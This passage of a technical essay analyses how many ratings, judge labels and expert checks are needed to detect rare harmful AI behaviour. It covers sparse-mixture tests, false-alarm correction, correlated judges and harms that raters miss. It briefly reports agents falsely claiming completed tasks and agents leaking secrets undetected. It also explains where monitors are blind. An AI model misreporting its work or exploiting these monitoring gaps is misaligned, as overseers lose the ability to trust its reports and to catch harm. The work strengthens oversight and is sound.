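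### Ratings that occur only after harm

Detection takes on the order of 1/p² ratings because harmful and harmless conversations can receive the same ratings. If harmful conversations sometimes receive a rating that harmless ones never do, Q(x) is zero for that rating, χ² is infinite, and the bound no longer applies. One such rating proves that the failure exists. If a share κ of harmful conversations receive it, the overseer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one among about 3/(pκ) ratings. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) describes the corresponding test, which sounds the alarm as soon as one such observation appears, as trivial.

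Suppose users can report a dangerous dose of medicine, and nobody does so by mistake. If 80% of affected users report it, the overseer needs about 3,700 ratings, close to the number needed with perfect labels. If only 5% do, the overseer needs about 60,000.

Users sometimes report harmless conversations by mistake, but this matters little if it is rare enough. With 80% of affected users reporting, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the overseer needs about 20,000 ratings if users falsely report 1 in 500 harmless conversations, about 5,500 if they report 1 in 5,000, and about 2,000 if they report none. The number of ratings needed changes from scaling as 1/p² to scaling as 1/p roughly where false reports become rarer than true ones.

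One formula covers both cases. According to Pensia and colleagues, the number of samples needed to tell apart two distributions that are equally likely beforehand is roughly 1 divided by their squared *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. If a report has a background rate b and the failure raises it by δ, the main term in the squared distance is (√(b + δ) − √b)². When b is zero, this term equals δ, which is proportional to p. When b is much larger than δ, it is close to δ²/(4b), which is proportional to p².

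### Rare cases in the tail of a score

Star ratings have only five values, and in the example 2% of harmless conversations receive the worst one. A finer score, such as a suspicion score that a judge gives every conversation, can do better if extreme values are very rare among harmless conversations. Statisticians have studied this problem as the detection of *sparse mixtures*, in which a small, unknown part of a sample comes from a different distribution from the rest.

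In the standard version, harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by μ. The overseer sees all the scores but does not know which are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 scores is harmful, a sample of fewer than a thousand may well contain no harmful case, and the mean starts to be useful only near a million scores. Cai and Wu point out that between these sizes, most tests based on the mean, the variance and similar averages have no power to detect that harmful scores are present.

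Yuri Ingster worked out how large μ must be for any test to succeed in this range. For very large samples, the best test is almost always right when μ is above this *detection boundary*, and no test is much better than guessing when μ is below it. But the best test depends on both p and μ, which an overseer looking for an unknown problem does not know.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, removed this requirement by extending an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's example, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising, and called this *higher criticism*. Donoho and Jin apply this test at every threshold instead of only at 5%. For each threshold, they count the scores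 above it, subtract the number expected from harmless scores alone, and divide by the standard error of that number. The largest result is the test statistic. They prove that for large samples this test succeeds wherever the best test would.

The table shows how large a shift must be for the overseer to detect it at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. The figures for the mean use a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power. The figures for the detection boundary come from the large-sample formula, so they are only a rough guide for small samples.

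| Number of scores | Harmful cases expected | Shift needed to detect by the mean | Shift at the detection boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 45 standard deviations | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 10 | 25 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 300,000 | 300 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a case that matches the running example, with a million scores, a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a shift of two standard deviations. A test of the mean at the 5% significance level would detect the presence of harmful cases only about 64% of the time. In 100 simulated samples with harmful cases and 100 without, the higher criticism values of the two groups were well separated.

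The advantage comes from using a high threshold. About 22,750 of a million harmless scores exceed 2, and the harmful cases add about 480, or 3.2 standard errors. Only about 483 harmless scores exceed 3.3, and the harmful cases add 96, or 4.4 standard errors. Harmful scores are most common around 2, but they stand out more at 3.3 because harmless scores become rare faster as the threshold rises. Trying every threshold also makes it more likely that one will look surprising by chance, so the test needs a higher critical value. In simulations of a slightly modified version of the statistic, the critical value for a 5% false alarm rate is about 3.2 to 3.3, compared with 1.645 for a single threshold chosen in advance.

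Extreme ratings can reveal harm even when the average does not change. If some users love a behaviour and others hate it, there may be more very high and very low scores but the same average. Cai and Wu show that when harmful cases add such variation, a test can detect them at very low prevalence if the added variance is larger than the ordinary variance. When the harmful cases differ in severity, detection can depend mainly on the most severe ones.

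All of this requires the overseer to know the distribution of harmless scores, especially in the extreme tail, where data are scarcest. Donoho and Jin ran into this difficulty with gene data from leukaemia patients. Higher criticism gave a p-value of about 0.00005 when they simulated the harmless case from a bell curve, but about 0.01 when they created it by shuffling the real data. The second p-value is still evidence against the harmless case, but it is about 200 times larger. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops tests for cases where the harmless distribution is unknown.

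*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) treats identifying the harmful cases as a separate task. In the simulated example, about 580 conversations score above 3.3. An overseer who read them all would find about 97 harmful ones and miss the other 900 or so, which are mixed in with nearly a million harmless conversations.

### One score for a long task

Dilution also occurs within a single conversation or task. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a job and receive one score at the end. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a 100-step job would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one harmful step. Many jobs would therefore include a failure, but the score for a job with one harmful step would also depend on the other 99 steps.

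How much this matters depends on how the score is calculated. If a job's score is the sum of its step scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful step lowers the score by two points, the overseer needs about 15,500 jobs to detect the fall in the mean. These jobs contain 1.5 million steps, the same number that a test of the mean would need if each step were scored separately. Adding up the scores within a job therefore loses no information beyond what averaging the step scores would lose.

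An overseer can learn more from the ratings if it also has a record of the steps in each job. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a learner that sees every action but receives only the sum of the scores. The learner estimates the value of each action by least squares, which works because different jobs contain different actions. If the overseer already suspects a particular action, comparing jobs with and without it would take about 1,800 jobs instead of 15,500. Both groups also come from the same period, so a drifting baseline distorts the comparison much less.

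A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a series of steps can be far less informative than the sum of the steps' values. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) assume that the probability of a thumbs-up rises with this sum along an S-shaped curve. After many good steps in a row, the sum lies on the flat upper part of the curve, where one bad step hardly changes the probability.

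Suppose each good step adds 0.1 to the total and a harmful step subtracts 2. After 100 good steps, the chance of a thumbs-down is about 1 in 22,000, and one harmful step raises it only to 1 in 3,000. If the rater instead judges ten steps at a time, one harmful step raises the chance from 27% to 73%. Detecting the harmful steps would take roughly 200,000 jobs with one verdict per job, but about 5,700 jobs with one verdict for every ten steps.

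Du and colleagues prove that this penalty is unavoidable in the worst case. They measure *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best possible behaviour. With thumbs feedback, regret grows exponentially with the length of the segment each verdict covers, whatever the learning method. Splitting a job into more segments therefore helps greatly with thumbs feedback, but hardly at all with summed scores. Learning from one thumb per job is still possible, and *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for it. Raters can also choose among several grades for the whole job, which *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) recommends as more expressive than a yes or no and still easy to give.

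Theorists disagree about how much is lost by rating only whole jobs instead of each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds no inherent statistical gap between the two, provided that the data cover the relevant situations well enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps, so that step labels require 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. The first result is measured in jobs and assumes good coverage, while the second is measured in labelled examples and assumes that no step is redundant. Good coverage is hard to achieve for a rare failure, because the relevant situations are by definition scarce in the data.

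*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models to check solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained on labels for each step did better than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct, at every amount of data tested. One problem with checking only the final answer was that faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right one.

That problem is worse for harm. An agent that copies a password into a public file and then completes its job may get full marks. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner with only final scores can test a step only through its effect on the distribution of those scores. If the leak doesn't change that distribution, no number of scores will reveal it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of information. It guarantees that predicting outcomes successfully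 requires information about the steps, but this guarantee weakens as the link between steps and outcome becomes looser.

### What the full distribution and the link to each conversation recover

Companies usually hold more detailed data than they report. Keeping the count of each rating, instead of only the mean, reduces the number of ratings needed in the running example from 1.5 million to 199,000 and takes almost no extra storage. It also reveals changes that don't affect the mean. But the number of ratings needed still grows as 1/p² as long as harmless conversations can receive every rating on the scale.

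Asking users why they disliked a reply helps in a similar way. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that users of a public chatbot gave 2.2% of replies a thumbs-down, mostly because the reply was nonsensical or off topic, and marked 0.1% as inappropriate. If a harmful behaviour raised both shares by the same small amount, detecting it from the "inappropriate" marks would take about 1/22 as many ratings as detecting it from all thumbs-downs.

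Keeping each rating linked to its conversation helps more, because it changes how quickly the number of ratings needed grows as the failure gets rarer. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies Le Cam's method to comparisons whose contexts are known. Raters slightly prefer one of two answers in a small fraction α of contexts, and in the rest they choose each answer half the time. The number of comparisons needed to learn which answer they prefer grows with 1/α, and an overseer who can recognise the rare contexts can achieve this rate. Suppose that α is 1 in 1,000 and that raters in the rare contexts choose one answer 60% of the time. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, the overseer needs about 68 comparisons from those contexts, which means collecting about 68,000 in all. An overseer who has only the pooled choices, without their contexts, needs about 68 million.

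An overseer can often use the link without knowing the rare contexts in advance. In the running example, about one in 26 of the one-star conversations is harmful. Experts who read 77 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and it takes about 3,700 ratings to collect that many. With a random sample, they would have to read 2,995 conversations for the same chance. Both reading counts grow with 1/p. A drifting baseline no longer matters, because one confirmed failure is enough.

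## Errors by human raters and automated judges

An overseer with an automated judge can usually get enough labels. But automated judges and human raters both make mistakes, and when harm is rare, their false alarms can easily outnumber the harmful conversations they catch.

If a share p of conversations is harmful, a judge with sensitivity s correctly flags a share sp of all conversations. It also wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, which make up 1 − p of the total. The flagged share is therefore

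q = sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are harmful (p = 0.001), and that the judge flags 90% of harmful conversations (s = 0.9) and 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01). Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flagged share is therefore 1.089%, almost eleven times the prevalence, and about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

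People who overlook this commit the *base-rate fallacy* of assuming that an accurate detector must usually be right when it raises an alarm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring AI models, guards against the fallacy by scoring detectors as if 8% of cases were bad, its estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use. At that rate, 89% of the judge's flags in the running example would be real. The share in the example is much lower only because the harm there is 80 times rarer.

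### Correcting the flagged share

An overseer who knows s and f can solve the equation for the prevalence:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the estimator gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true prevalence.

A small error in f can change the estimate a lot, because the formula subtracts one number from another that is only slightly larger. If the overseer believes that f is 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimated prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.044%, and at 1.089% it falls to zero. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 would raise the estimate only to 0.113%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes Pinterest's measurement system, likewise concludes that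 the false positive rate dominates the error for rare violations.

Judging more conversations does not help when the judge's false positive rate, f, is too uncertain. If a model's prevalence of harm, p, is 0.001, a judge with f = 0.01 and a sensitivity, s, of 0.9 flags 1.089% of conversations. A judge with f = 0.01089 flags the same share for a model that is never harmful. An overseer who cannot rule out the higher value of f cannot tell the two cases apart, even by judging every conversation of the week. In general, the prevalence is indistinguishable from zero once f is uncertain by more than p(s − f), which is slightly less than p when the judge is good. If the overseer knew f exactly, about 80,000 judged conversations would be enough to detect the harm with 80% power.

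To learn f, the overseer has to run the judge on conversations that experts have confirmed as harmless and count the false alarms. Knowing f to within 0.0005, with 95% confidence, takes

3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99/0.0005² ≈ 152,000

such conversations. Even then, the estimated prevalence could be off by 0.00056, more than half its true value. The overseer could reach the same accuracy without any judge by having experts label about 12,000 random conversations. Measuring f is harder because false alarms are ten times as common as the harm, so their number fluctuates more, and this fluctuation carries over to the estimate.

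### OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies

Few companies have published figures for events this rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe users rather than harmful replies, but the measurement problem is the same.

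OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially. It also says that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can have a large effect on the result. A footnote compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, a test with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick person it flagged.

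But the post gives no error rates or intervals, so readers can't judge how much the figures depend on false alarms. This matters most for the smallest figure, the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A false positive rate of 0.01% would produce that figure even if no such messages existed.

Experts can also disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians who assessed replies in these areas agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were assessing serious situations, so they would presumably agree more often about ordinary conversations. But if experts wrongly marked even one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, they would double the apparent prevalence in the running example. Labels can serve as ground truth only if false alarms are much rarer than the harm.

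### Checking flagged and unflagged conversations

The overseer can avoid most of these difficulties by having experts read the conversations the judge flags. In the example, 8.3% of flagged conversations are harmful, so 35 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one real case. The judge must process about 3,200 conversations to produce that many flags. With random sampling, the experts would have to read 2,995 conversations for the same chance. The overseer doesn't need to know f, because the experts discard the false alarms one by one.

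Checking flags also lets experts estimate part of the prevalence, the share of all conversations that are both harmful and flagged by the judge. It equals the flagged share multiplied by the fraction of flags that experts confirm, or 1.089% × 8.3% = 0.09%. Estimating it to within 50% takes about 170 checked flags, and to within 10% about 4,300. Estimating the whole prevalence to within 50% and 10% by random sampling would take 15,400 and 384,000 labels, respectively.

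The judge's flags are little help in estimating the remaining part, the harm it missed. In the example, about 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful. Experts must read about 30,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, or to show that such cases are no more common than that. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the judge could still be missing harm in about 1 in 1,000 conversations, which is as high as the total rate of harm in the example.

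Testing the judge on known harmful cases can be a much easier way to measure how much it misses. If it flags 90 of 100 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%. Dividing the 0.09% by these two values gives a prevalence between 0.095% and 0.11%. But the cases must resemble the harm that occurs in real use. Cases that the judge found are useless here, since it flagged all of them, and red-team cases may be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones.

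Sensitivity can differ greatly between kinds of failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents that claimed to have completed a customer's request, such as a refund, when the database showed that they had not. Advani tested how well five judge models, with five kinds of prompt, could separate these cases from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification.

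The judges tended to take confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. When an agent used such language, their ratings of task completion were 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the true outcome. A judge's record on failures that agents openly admit may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on failures that agents present as successes. Simple classifiers that Advani trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. For the same amount of human review, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

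### Prediction-powered inference and the factor of two

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines a judge with a limited number of expert labels. The judge labels a large set of conversations, and both the judge and experts label a small random sample. In the small sample, the overseer calculates how far the judge's flagged share exceeds the true harmful share. The overseer then subtracts this excess from the flagged share in the large set to estimate the prevalence.

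Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate that is correct on average whatever errors the judge makes, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose experts label 15,400 random conversations. On average, 15 are harmful, and the judge raises about 154 false alarms. If the overseer ignored the judge and counted only the 15 harmful conversations, the standard error would be about 0.00025. With prediction-powered inference, the false alarms also enter the calculation, and the standard error is larger, at about 0.0008.

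An improved version avoids this by giving the judge less weight. The overseer starts with the harmful share in the labelled sample and then adjusts it if the judge flagged more or fewer conversations there than in the large set. The adjustment is the difference between the two flagged shares, multiplied by a weight λ. In the example, the best λ is about 0.083. With unlimited judge labels, the fraction of expert labels saved is the squared correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth:

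ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)²/(q(1 − q)) ≈ 0.073.

To estimate the prevalence to within 50%, the overseer therefore needs about 14,200 expert labels with the judge instead of 15,400 without it, a reduction of only about 7%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this is the best anyone can do under fairly general conditions. Their result covers every unbiased method that combines a random sample of expert labels with any number of judge labels and treats the judge as a black box. They also showed that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good answer, then the squared correlation ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

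Dorner and colleagues had the newest AI models in mind, which may be more capable than any available judge. When harm is rare, the condition often holds for a different reason, which is that the model gives harmless answers more often than the judge is right. In the running example, the model gives a harmless answer 99.9% of the time, and the judge agrees with the truth 98.99% of the time. Even an excellent judge may fall under the theorem, because the theorem applies unless the judge is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Agreement is also a poor measure of a judge's quality here, since a judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth 99.9% of the time but has zero correlation with it.

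Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can therefore at most halve the number of labels. A judge that catches every harmful conversation comes very close to this limit if it raises as many false alarms as there are harmful conversations. In their experiments with question answering and chatbot comparisons, the possible reduction was almost always less than a factor of two. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one.

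For this purpose, an overseer should usually prefer a judge that raises few false alarms to one that catches more harmful conversations. A judge that misses half of all harmful conversations but has a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000 would reduce the number of labels needed by 25%, more than three times the reduction from the judge in the example. A judge that catches more may be better for an overseer who wants to find as many harmful conversations as possible and can check the false alarms.

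*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods and proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight has the lowest possible variance. The table applies the paper's formulas to the running example, assuming unlimited judge labels and a target of estimating the rate to within 50% of its true value.

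| Method | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with s and f measured on random conversations | 194,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | 154,000 |
| Expert labels without a judge | 15,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 14,200 |
| Checking flagged conversations only | 170, but this measures only the harm that the judge caught |

The last method needs so few labels because the experts read selected conversations rather than a random sample. The theorem does not cover overseers who choose which conversations to check, and Dorner and colleagues name such selection as one way around their result.

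### Intervals and tests for imperfect judges

Many evaluations report the judge's raw percentage without any interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan-Gladen estimator with an interval that also covers the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated prevalence is roughly

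[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²,

where n is the number of judged conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations used to measure f and s. Judging more conversations shrinks only the first term.

Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to decide how to divide the expert labels between harmless and harmful cases. When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so the uncertainty about s hardly matters, and the best split in the example is about 330 harmless cases for every harmful one. With 1,000 labels split this way, the 95% interval for the prevalence would run from zero to about 0.8%. If experts instead labelled 1,000 random conversations and found one failure, the upper limit would be 0.56%.

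The method works much better for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be useless for estimating a prevalence of 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator despite its larger variance because it remains valid when the labelled set has a different mix of cases from real use. This is useful for rare harm, since an overseer will often add known harmful cases to the labelled set to have enough of them. These additions would bias prediction-powered inference unless the overseer corrected for them. But the advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on the labelled set as in real use, which may well not be true.

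*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when an overseer measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. For one judge marking answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.09 on Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On these questions, an overseer who used the same error rates for both models could confidently favour the wrong one. The resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), so it is larger for weaker judges.

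Small changes in the judge's error rates can cause this problem when harm is rare, even with a good judge. Suppose a new version of a model is exactly as harmful as the old one, but its writing style raises the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. If the estimate still used the old error rates, the estimated prevalence would more than double, from 0.1% to 0.21%. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

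*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. The test converts that limit into a limit on the flagged share, using the same equation as above, and then lowers it to allow for errors in the estimates of s and f. This keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model at or below a chosen level. The test has more power than one based on expert labels alone only if the judge is good enough. Feng and colleagues also found that it has much less power than it would if s and f were known exactly.

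Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, but the judge in the running example would not be good enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000. To certify a perfectly harmless model 80% of the time, the overseer would need to measure f on about 77,000 checked harmless conversations. By the rule of three, 2,995 expert labels would certify the same model every time.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to get more from a small number of labels. They estimate the failure rate together with s and f, but restrict s and f to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that groups conversations by the judge's confidence. These reductions are useful but small compared with the gaps between methods in the table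 above.

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, corrects its judge's results with the Rogan-Gladen formula and repeatedly resamples the labelled data so that its intervals include the uncertainty about s and f. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that many tools do not separate the labels used to improve a judge from those used to test it, which can make the judge look more accurate than it is.

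### A judge that caught one defect in five

The formulas apply only if the harm affects the judge's verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with thorough human review of an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. Over several batches, it caught about 18%. The numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the batch with nine problems runs from 6% to 55%.

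In another batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen estimator cannot correct such a result. When the flagged share q is zero, it gives a prevalence of zero or less for any judge whose sensitivity s exceeds its false positive rate f. For a check that never responds to these defects, s and f are both zero, so q is zero at any prevalence and the formula divides zero by zero.

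The AI judge behind the check had flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described faults in confirming an order or keeping track of the shopping cart. But its score sheet had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The final check didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The developers could have found many of the defects without a better judge or more data by reading the notes.

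When a check has such a low sensitivity, the true rate of defects may be several times the share it flags. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a flagged share of 10% with a sensitivity of 20% would imply that half of all conversations are defective if there are no false alarms, and a third if the false-alarm rate, f, is 5%. They present this only as an illustration because they did not measure f and their sensitivity figure refers to recurring problems rather than single conversations. Their test conversations also included an unusually large share of the situations that the check handled worst.

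Human reviewers overlooked defects too. Two people independently reviewed 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, and eight conversations were marked by both. If all the marked defects were real and each reviewer missed defects independently of the other, there would be about 15 × 9/8 ≈ 17 defective conversations in total. The first reviewer would then have caught about 89% of them and the second about 53%. If some defects were hard for both reviewers to see, the total would be higher, but nobody could tell that from their labels alone.

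### Combining several judges

Using several judges could in principle solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose a conversation counts as flagged only if two judges flag it, each with s = 0.9 and f = 0.01. If their errors are independent, they will both flag 81% of harmful conversations and only 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. About 89% of these joint flags would be correct, compared with 8% of flags from one judge. A majority vote of three such judges would catch 97% of harmful conversations, and 77% of its flags would be correct.

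However, judges built on similar AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge wrongly flags a harmless conversation with probability f, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both wrongly flag it with probability f² + ρf(1 − f). With f = 1% and ρ = 0.56, that is 0.56%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent, and only 13% of the conversations flagged by both judges would be harmful.

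In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two responses, and measured a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Ten judges made from five smaller open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, had a lower average correlation of 0.21 but were right only 63% of the time.

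The design effect, described earlier for conversations from the same user, also applies to judges. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring this correlation makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared better and worse responses on samples of 100 pairs. A test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

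Adding more judges improves accuracy little when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

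Voting can reduce accuracy. On safety comparisons, the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding smaller open models and other leading models raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71%, probably because open and leading models shared fewer errors with each other than with models of their own kind. Adding a weaker judge can therefore help if it makes different mistakes from the others.

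Majority voting treats all raters as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that instead estimates each rater's error rates, without ground truth. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's s and f by comparing the rater's labels with the guess, and uses these estimates to calculate how likely each item is to be harmful. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

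This can work because the pattern of agreement among raters depends on their error rates. Three raters can produce eight combinations of verdicts on a conversation, and seven of the frequencies of these combinations are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false positive rates. With enough data, the overseer can solve for all seven if the raters' errors are independent and their labels are better than chance.

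The Dawid-Skene method assumes that judges make errors independently, and it can fail when they don't. If three judges all flag the same 0.5% of harmless conversations, perhaps because these discuss drug doses responsibly, the method would probably count those conversations as harmful and estimate a prevalence of about 0.6% when the true figure is 0.1%. It would also overlook any harm that all three judges miss. Kohli found that this method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods had access to the correct answers. Reading a few dozen of the unanimously flagged conversations would reveal the shared false alarms much more directly.

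### Harm that only a minority of raters recognise

Raters may disagree because some recognise a harm that others cannot see. A coded insult may be obvious only to members of the group it targets, and a dangerous drug combination only to a pharmacist. Voting treats such disagreement as error, as do most of the methods above. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree on the correct label or settle their differences by a fixed procedure.

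Suppose that one rater in ten recognises a certain harm and the rest see nothing wrong. A single random rater flags it 10% of the time, but a majority vote of five raters flags it only 0.9% of the time, because at least three would have to recognise it. With 51 raters, the chance is practically zero. Adding raters normally makes a majority vote more reliable, but here it makes the vote more likely to miss the harm. The Dawid-Skene method may increase that risk further, since it would treat the raters who see the harm as prone to false alarms and give their verdicts less weight.

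An overseer who keeps the individual verdicts can instead have a specialist review every conversation that at least one of five raters flagged. This would catch 41% of the harmful conversations in the example. If each rater also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the specialist would have to read about 5% of all rated conversations. If 1 in 1,000 rated conversations is harmful, fewer than 1 in 100 of those the specialist reads would be.

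## Harmful behaviour that raters do not mark down

When one rater in ten recognises a harm, it still lowers some ratings, and an overseer who keeps the individual ratings can investigate. Other harms do not lower ratings, because the users who experience them are as satisfied as other users, or more so. An overseer can measure and correct for random labelling errors, but collecting more ratings will not reveal a harm that raters have no complaint about.

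Suppose that a share a of harmless conversations and a share b of harmful ones get a thumbs-up. At prevalence p, the overall thumbs-up share is

(1 − p)a + pb.

If a and b are equal, p cancels out and the share is a however common the harm is, so the prevalence is not identifiable from the ratings. In terms of Le Cam's method, the total variation distance between the rating distributions of a harmless model and a harmful one is zero, so no test of the ratings can tell the two models apart better than guessing.

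The figures in the following table are invented. In every row, harmless conversations get a thumbs-up 75% of the time, and the rows differ in how users rate the harmful ones.

| Thumbs-up share of harmful conversations | Overall share, no harm | Overall share, p = 0.1% | Overall share, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 74.98% | 74.0% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 75% | 75.01% | 75.5% |

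In the last row, more data makes the overseer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer compares a harmless version of a model with one that does harm in 5% of conversations, and launches whichever gets the higher thumbs-up share. With 1,000 ratings of each version, the developer picks the harmful one about 60% of the time. This rises to 79% with 10,000 ratings and 99.5% with 100,000. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the difference between the versions is so small that it would take about 250 million ratings of each for the developer to pick the harmful one that often.

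An overseer who knew a and b could still calculate the prevalence in the last row, as the Rogan-Gladen estimator does for a judge. But that requires rated conversations that are already known to be harmful. Without them, a rise from 75% to 75.5% looks like an improvement.

### Ratings of conversations that could disempower users

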